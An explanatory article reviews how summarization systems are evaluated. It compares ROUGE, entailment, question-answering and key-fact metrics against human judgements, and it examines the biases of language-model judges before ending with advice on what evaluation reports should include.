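The experts were not very consistent at first either. Their first-round agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.41, lower than the crowd workers' 0.49. It rose to 0.71 after a second round in which they rechecked large disagreements and could see each other's scores. The second round probably corrected mistakes, but it may also have moved some scores towards the majority, as the researchers acknowledge. All the judges also saw the reference summary among those they were rating, which could have made their standard closer to ROUGE's.

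Averaging removes much of this noise from system rankings. *Assessing the Effect of Inconsistent Assessors on Summarization Evaluation* (Owczarzak, Rankel and colleagues, 2012) examined this with data from the Text Analysis Conference. According to Fabbri and colleagues, it found that inconsistent assessors hardly affected the system rankings but made the summary-level rankings unstable. This is one reason summary-level correlations are usually lower than system-level ones. Another is that averaging also removes random errors in the metric's own scores.

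### When the judges use the reference too

If Lei and Huang's explanation were the only one, ROUGE should agree with people who compare summaries with the reference. *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2023) provides a test. It compares six systems on medical reviews published by Cochrane, which combine the results of many trials, which may conflict, into a conclusion about a treatment. The systems read the abstracts of the trials, and the reference was the conclusion written by the review's authors.

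Two annotators with biomedical training compared about 100 summaries per system with the references. They checked whether each summary and its reference had the same population, intervention and outcome (PIO), for example women with gestational diabetes, the drug metformin and blood pressure. They also recorded whether each text reported a positive effect, a negative effect or no effect. In a separate test, five raters saw the reference and two summaries and chose the summary that reflected the reference's content more accurately. All six systems were trained on this collection, so differences between trained and prompted systems can't explain the results.

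The table gives each system's rank. "PIO overlap", an automatic score that Wang and colleagues proposed, counts how many of the population, intervention and outcome phrases in the reference also appear in the summary.

| System | ROUGE | PIO overlap | Raters' choice | PIO agreement | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITTC-1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| ITTC-2 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| BART-large | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
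| LED-base-16k | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| SciSpace | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| BART | 6 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

ROUGE's ranking of the systems has a tau of 0.07 with the raters' choice, −0.47 with PIO agreement and −0.20 with the direction of effect. With six systems, a random order would produce a tau of −0.47 or lower 14% of the time, so the table alone is weak evidence that ROUGE ranks such systems backwards. Across about 600 individual summaries, ROUGE's correlation with PIO agreement, direction, strength of claim and fluency was between −0.04 and 0.01, so it evidently carried almost no information about any of them, even though the judges saw the same pair of texts that ROUGE was computed from.

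Stock phrases are a likely reason the rankings disagree. The systems overused expressions learned from the training summaries. Some seven-word sequences appeared in up to 70% of a system's summaries, far more often than in those written by people. The stock phrase "there is insufficient evidence to support the use" can match many references word for word. It also states a conclusion about the treatment, so a system that overuses it may score higher on overlap while reporting the wrong result.

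A reference-based score did work when it counted the relevant content. PIO overlap had a tau of 0.87 with the annotators' ranking for PIO agreement, and a correlation of 0.36 across individual summaries. It did not help with the direction of effect, where its summary-level correlation was 0.03, because a summary can name the right patients and drug but still be wrong about whether the drug works.

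The human rankings were unstable as well. When Wang and colleagues resampled the raters' choices, the new rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the original. The ROUGE ranking also changed on the public leaderboard, which used all the test reviews and ROUGE-L instead of an average of three ROUGE scores. There, BART-large ranked last of these six systems instead of third.

The raters' preferences were also almost unrelated to how well the systems reported the direction of a treatment's effect, the most important fact in a medical summary (tau = −0.07). The raters ranked ITTC-2 second overall, although it agreed with the reference on direction least often. Wang and colleagues suggest that errors in fluency or PIO may have been easier to notice, or more common. A metric that matched the raters' overall preferences perfectly would therefore also have ranked ITTC-2 second.

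## Automatic scores that read the source article

Many of the problems with overlap scores come from the reference summary, so one remedy is to compare the generated summary with the source article instead. This removes the reference writer's errors and habits from the score. The score can still disagree with human judgements, because the program can be wrong about whether the article supports what the summary says.

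Durmus, He and Diab (2020), in *FEQA*, give an example from a system of the time. An article reports that the world's oldest person has died, a few weeks after her 117th birthday. It gives her date of birth as March 5, 1898, and mentions that she lived through two world wars. The system wrote:

> The world's oldest person has died on March 5, 1898.

All ten words in the summary occur in the article, so its word precision against the article is 10/10, even though the date in the summary is her date of birth.

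### One sentence checked in three ways

An entailment model estimates the probability that the article implies the summary sentence. This article implies that the woman has died, but not that she died in 1898, so a good model gives the sentence a low probability. For a longer summary, a program can average the probabilities of its sentences. A sentence's probability doesn't show which part of it is wrong.

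FEQA uses questions and answers instead:

1. It marks the important phrases in the summary, such as "the world's oldest person" and "March 5, 1898".
2. A trained model turns each phrase into a question that the phrase answers, such as "When did the world's oldest person die?"
3. A reading-comprehension model looks for the answer to each question in the article.
4. The program compares the two answers by the words they share, and averages the results.

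For the date question, the answer from the article is "a few weeks after celebrating her 117th birthday". This has no words in common with "March 5, 1898", so the score is 0. The other question, "Who died on March 5, 1898?", has no correct answer. The reading model might still answer "the world's oldest person", which scores 1. If it answers "the great-grandmother", the score is 0, although the article uses both phrases for the same woman. Step 4 compares answers by word overlap, so it has the usual problem with synonyms.

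A language model can also split the summary into claims and check each one against the article. This summary claims that the world's oldest person has died and that the death was on March 5, 1898. The article supports one of these two claims, so faithfulness is 1/2. The list of claims shows where the error is, but if the model splits the summary incorrectly, the score will be wrong too.

Studies disagree about which method works best. Durmus and colleagues report that FEQA was the only score in their comparison that correlated with human judgements on XSum. Maynez and colleagues, also using XSum, found a correlation of 0.431 for entailment and almost none for a different question-answering score. These results may depend more on the particular models than on the methods. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) tested short hotel descriptions and found a correlation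 of 0.08 for an older entailment model and 0.67 for a newer one trained on more data.

### Coverage without a reference

To score coverage without a reference, someone lists the key facts of the source article and checks which of them the summary contains. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *UniSumEval*, did this for 225 texts from nine fields, including news, government reports, science fiction and meetings:

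1. GPT-4-turbo, a language model, listed up to 20 key facts for each text.
2. Three other models reviewed the list, and the researchers dropped any fact that most of them rejected.
3. People removed remaining facts that were unimportant, incorrect or irrelevant.
4. People marked which sentences of each summary conveyed each fact.

This gives two scores:

> completeness = key facts found in the summary ÷ all key facts
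>
> conciseness = summary sentences that convey a key fact ÷ all summary sentences

Suppose the list for the article above has four facts: the woman has died, she was 117, she was born in 1898, and she lived through two world wars. The summary conveys only the first, so its completeness is 0.25. The article also mentions the invention of television and the Wright brothers' flight. Adding both to the list lowers completeness to 0.17, while limiting the list to her death and age raises it to 0.50. Every fact counts equally, as with atomic content units but unlike in the Pyramid method, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge this equal weighting as a limitation.

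With this method, the person or program that lists the facts decides what matters, instead of the reference writer. In UniSumEval, this was mainly GPT-4-turbo. People kept 2,509 of the 2,673 facts they reviewed (94%), but they were asked to accept or reject facts, not to add missing ones. GPT-4-turbo also wrote one of the nine sets of summaries, and its summaries had the highest completeness, averaging 64% across the nine fields. It may have been the best summariser, since it also scored highest on conciseness. But its completeness score could also be high because it tended to choose the same kinds of facts for its summaries as for its lists.

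### Agreement with people in nine fields

The researchers deliberately chose 225 difficult texts, keeping only those for which a language model had flagged a hallucination in at least one of the nine systems' summaries. Three annotators then checked every sentence of the 2,025 summaries, and a summary's faithfulness was the share of its sentences without an error.

The table shows how strongly automatic scores correlated with human faithfulness scores across individual summaries. The averages cover the eight fields that have reference summaries.

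| Score | Method | Average correlation | Lowest and highest field |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | Words shared with the reference | 0.15 | 0.04 to 0.30 |
| QAFactEval | Questions and answers | 0.10 | −0.15 to 0.45 |
| SummaC | Entailment | −0.07 | −0.21 to 0.13 |
| MiniCheck | Entailment | 0.17 | −0.10 to 0.69 |
| AlignScore | Entailment | 0.23 | 0.09 to 0.38 |
| FActScore | GPT-4-turbo checks separate claims | 0.02 | −0.11 to 0.10 |
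| G-Eval+ | GPT-4-turbo checks each sentence | 0.51 | 0.38 to 0.63 |

Three of the six source-based scores agreed less with human judgements than ROUGE-1 did, although ROUGE-1 doesn't use the source. Comparing summaries with the source article instead of a reference summary is therefore not enough to remove the disagreement. FActScore and G-Eval+ used the same language model and source texts. Lee and colleagues attribute FActScore's poor result to its splitting step, which often produced overlapping or incorrect claims.

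Source-based scores can also reverse a ranking of systems. On science fiction, MiniCheck ranked the nine systems in almost the opposite order to people (rank correlation −0.90), and on news QAFactEval's rank correlation was −0.73. One possible reason is that such scores are higher when a summary copies the article's wording. In 2020, Durmus and colleagues found that summaries with more rewording contained more errors. In UniSumEval, rewording was still correlated with lower faithfulness for the two small fine-tuned systems (−0.24), but not for the GPT and Claude models (0.05). A score that gives less credit to reworded text would therefore underrate the better systems.

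The result for G-Eval+ may be too favourable. Before judging a sentence, the annotators saw a verdict and a reason from another language model, Claude 2.1. Their labels matched its verdict 96% of the time. In a test, agreement between annotators rose from 0.28 to 0.63 when they had this help. The researchers inserted wrong verdicts to catch people who accepted every verdict, but the annotators could still have missed subtle errors that both language models missed.

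On completeness, GPT-4-turbo's ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with the human scores, compared with 0.22 for ROUGE-1. But ROUGE-1 did as well as GPT-4-turbo on government reports (0.61 against 0.59) and nearly as well on science fiction (0.60 against 0.68). Length may explain this, because when the reference is long, a longer summary tends to share more words with it and also to convey more key facts.

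### Seven more collections

*LLM-ReSum*, from April 2026, compares 14 automatic metrics and several language-model judges on seven collections of rated summaries. The table shows some of its results for accuracy, as Kendall's tau correlations with the human ratings. QuestEval is a question-answering score, and the last column is a majority vote of three language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

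| Collection | ROUGE-1 | BLEU | SummaC | QuestEval | Model judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval (news) | 0.47 | −0.21 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| XSum | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| Reddit posts | 0.19 | −0.02 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Scientific papers | 0.18 | −0.61 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Government reports | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.21 | −0.18 | 0.34 |
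| Patents | 0.80 | −0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

Judging by the significance tests, some rows compare whole systems and others compare individual summaries, so the values are comparable only within a row.

The model judges did best on all three news collections. On scientific papers, SummaC had a much higher tau than the judges, and for coverage of government reports, the judges' tau was 0, compared with 0.55 for ROUGE-2. *LLM-ReSum* attributes these failures to length and gives the average length of the papers and reports as about 27,000 words. This is probably a count of characters, because the paper also gives an average of 2,160 words for the SummEval articles, which Lee and colleagues put at 408. At the same ratio, the papers and reports would average about 5,000 words, which would mean the judges began to fail on much shorter documents than the paper suggests. A larger model may do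 better on long documents. In UniSumEval, GPT-4-turbo's completeness ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with human ratings on reports averaging about 6,300 words.

*LLM-ReSum* bases its exception for legal texts on the result for patents. That result, a tau of 0.80, is not statistically significant, and the values in that row are consistent with a comparison of only five systems. BLEU also counts exact terms, but its tau is −0.80.

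The comparison text might explain why BLEU and ROUGE have opposite signs. The paper describes its approach as reference-free but doesn't state which text it compared the summaries with when computing ROUGE and BLEU. If it used the source, BLEU's brevity penalty would dominate the score. For a summary one tenth as long as its source, the penalty is e^(1 − 10), or about 0.0001, and a slightly longer summary would score far higher regardless of its content.

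### Combining several scores

*Faithfulness metric fusion* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) tested whether a combination of scores agrees with people better than any single score. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, summarised SAMSum chat conversations as lists of points. People rated the faithfulness of each point in about 100 summaries, and the researchers averaged the ratings for each summary.

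| Score | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels each point faithful or not, with its confidence | Transcript | 0.578 |
| Model rates each point from 0 to 5 | Transcript | 0.465 |
| BERTScore | Reference | 0.221 |
| Model rates the whole summary from 0 to 5 | Transcript | 0.164 |
| ROUGE-2 | Reference | 0.148 |

The method in the first row uses the probability that the model assigns to its label, so "faithful" with a probability of 0.9 scores higher than "faithful" with a probability of 0.6.

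Checking one point at a time raised the correlation of the 0-to-5 ratings from 0.164 to 0.465 on the same transcripts. This may be partly because people also rated the points one by one. The summaries were already lists of points, so the method didn't need the splitting step that caused problems for FActScore.

The researchers then trained a program to weight the different scores to match the human ratings as closely as possible. On summaries, the combined score reached a correlation of 0.581, only 0.003 more than the best single score. With 100 summaries, the 95% confidence interval around 0.578 runs from about 0.43 to 0.70, so this gain is far too small to mean anything. Combining scores helped much more with long answers to questions, where the correlation rose from 0.659 to 0.795. It may be worth trying on other tasks, but for summaries there is no evidence yet that it justifies the extra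 work.

### When simple word overlap works

Schmidtová and colleagues found that a simple word count could compete with more complex methods. They studied hotel highlights, short promotional sentences that a language model writes from a hotel's description. About 20 people judged each of 120 highlights, and the researchers correlated each automatic score with the share of those people who found an error in the highlight.

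| Score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Newer entailment model | 0.67 |
| Word overlap | 0.63 |
| BERTScore | 0.57 |
| BLEU, without the brevity penalty | 0.51 |
| ROUGE-L (precision, recall or F1) | 0.38 to 0.56 |
| Similarity of LaBSE embeddings | 0.12 |

With 120 highlights, the difference between 0.67 and 0.63 could easily be due to chance. Word overlap also takes little computation and gives the same result every time, so the researchers recommend reporting it when no better measure is available.

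These scores compare the highlight with its source, the hotel's description. The study had no reference highlights because the aim was to produce about ten different highlights per hotel. It is therefore good evidence for counting words shared with the source, but not for scoring against a reference with ROUGE or BLEU.

Word overlap with the source works best when a hallucination brings in new words. One highlight in the study described views across the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. "Hudson" is not in the hotel's description, so the error lowers the score. The sentence about the world's oldest person uses only words from its article, so its error does not affect the score. Schmidtová and colleagues also warn that negation can make the count misleading. A summary that combines facts from several paragraphs has more opportunities to connect words from the source incorrectly than a highlight,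 which is a single short sentence about a hotel.

### Copying and omission

Durmus and colleagues left copied sentences out of their human evaluation because such sentences are very likely to be faithful. One system, PGC, copied about 70% of its CNN/DailyMail sentences from the source, either as a whole sentence or as an unbroken part of one. Of its remaining sentences, 70% were faithful, compared with 95% for BertSum, which copied much less. Counting every copied sentence as faithful raises the scores to about 91% and 96% and shrinks the gap from 25 points to five.

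Annotators in UniSumEval judged every sentence in the government report summaries by Phi-2, a small model, to be faithful, but those summaries contained only 19.5% of the key facts. GPT-4-turbo scored 98.8% for faithfulness, and its summaries contained 47.6% of the key facts. Ranking the two by faithfulness alone would put Phi-2 first, even though its summaries were less informative.

### Biases of language-model judges

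Language-model judges can be too strict or too lenient. Schmidtová and colleagues asked models to mark errors in hotel highlights. GPT-4o marked far more errors than people did, often for nonsensical reasons, while o3-mini marked very few, but those it marked were accurate. The models marked more errors when told to be more lenient.

The human annotations used as the standard in that test were also poor. Only 24% of the crowd workers passed the attention checks, and experts who reviewed a sample found no error in slightly over half of the passages the workers had marked. For shorter descriptions, GPT-4o's marks overlapped with those of one group of workers (F1 of 0.29) about as much as the two groups' marks overlapped with each other (0.28). GPT-4o's low agreement with the workers therefore doesn't show how often it was wrong.

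A judge can also react to things that have nothing to do with the content. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, call this rationalisation bias when the judge's explanation changes to fit such a cue. In most of their experiments, the two summaries were paraphrases with the same content. Five small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, judged which was better overall, using three kinds of prompt:

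- a direct prompt, which asks for a verdict and a short explanation
- a prompt with criteria, which tells the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency
- an evidence-first prompt, which makes the judge write notes with quotations, then score the summaries using only those notes

The researchers told the judges which summary came from a language model and which came from an older program, first with the labels swapped and then with the correct labels. In separate tests they padded one summary with redundant text or gave it a more confident tone. The table shows the range across the five judges.

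| Prompt | Verdict changed after the labels were corrected | Shift towards the padded summary | Shift towards the confident summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 76–85% | 4–11 points | 4–11 points |
| With criteria | 76–82% | 9–14 points | 8–14 points |
| Evidence first | 5–22% | 0–2 points | 0–2 points |

Listing criteria made the judges more sensitive to padding and tone, perhaps because they treated extra length as completeness and a confident tone as accuracy. With the direct prompt, 30% to 55% of the explanations for padded summaries matched the cue. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence that a judge based its verdict on the content.

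Writing down the evidence first greatly reduced these effects but produced more ties. A tie is the right verdict for two paraphrases, but it could also hide a small real difference. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and larger models may behave differently. They tested overall preference between two summaries. Padding and tone probably matter less when the task is to check whether an article supports a single claim, but their experiments don't test this.

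### What to report about a summariser

A report on a summarisation system should give separate figures for faithfulness and coverage, and state which text each score uses. It should also give the average length of the summaries and the share of sentences copied from the source. Without these last two figures, a reader can't tell whether a system gained coverage by writing more, or faithfulness by copying.

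The report should also explain where its standard came from. For a reference-based score, it should identify who wrote the references, for what purpose, and whether any of the systems trained on similar ones. For key facts, it should identify who listed them and whether anyone could add to the list. If a language model listed the facts or judged the summaries, the report should name the model and disclose whether it also wrote any of the summaries. It should also give the judge's agreement with people on texts of the same kind and length, since agreement on news is weak evidence of agreement on government reports.

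When two systems have similar scores, people should check their summaries against the source, without seeing the reference or the names of the systems. A small check can easily miss a real difference. If 95% of one system's summaries are faithful and 92% of another's, checking 100 from each gives about a 14% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 1,050 summaries from each system, if the two samples are independent. A developer who can't check that many should report the two systems as too close to rank.
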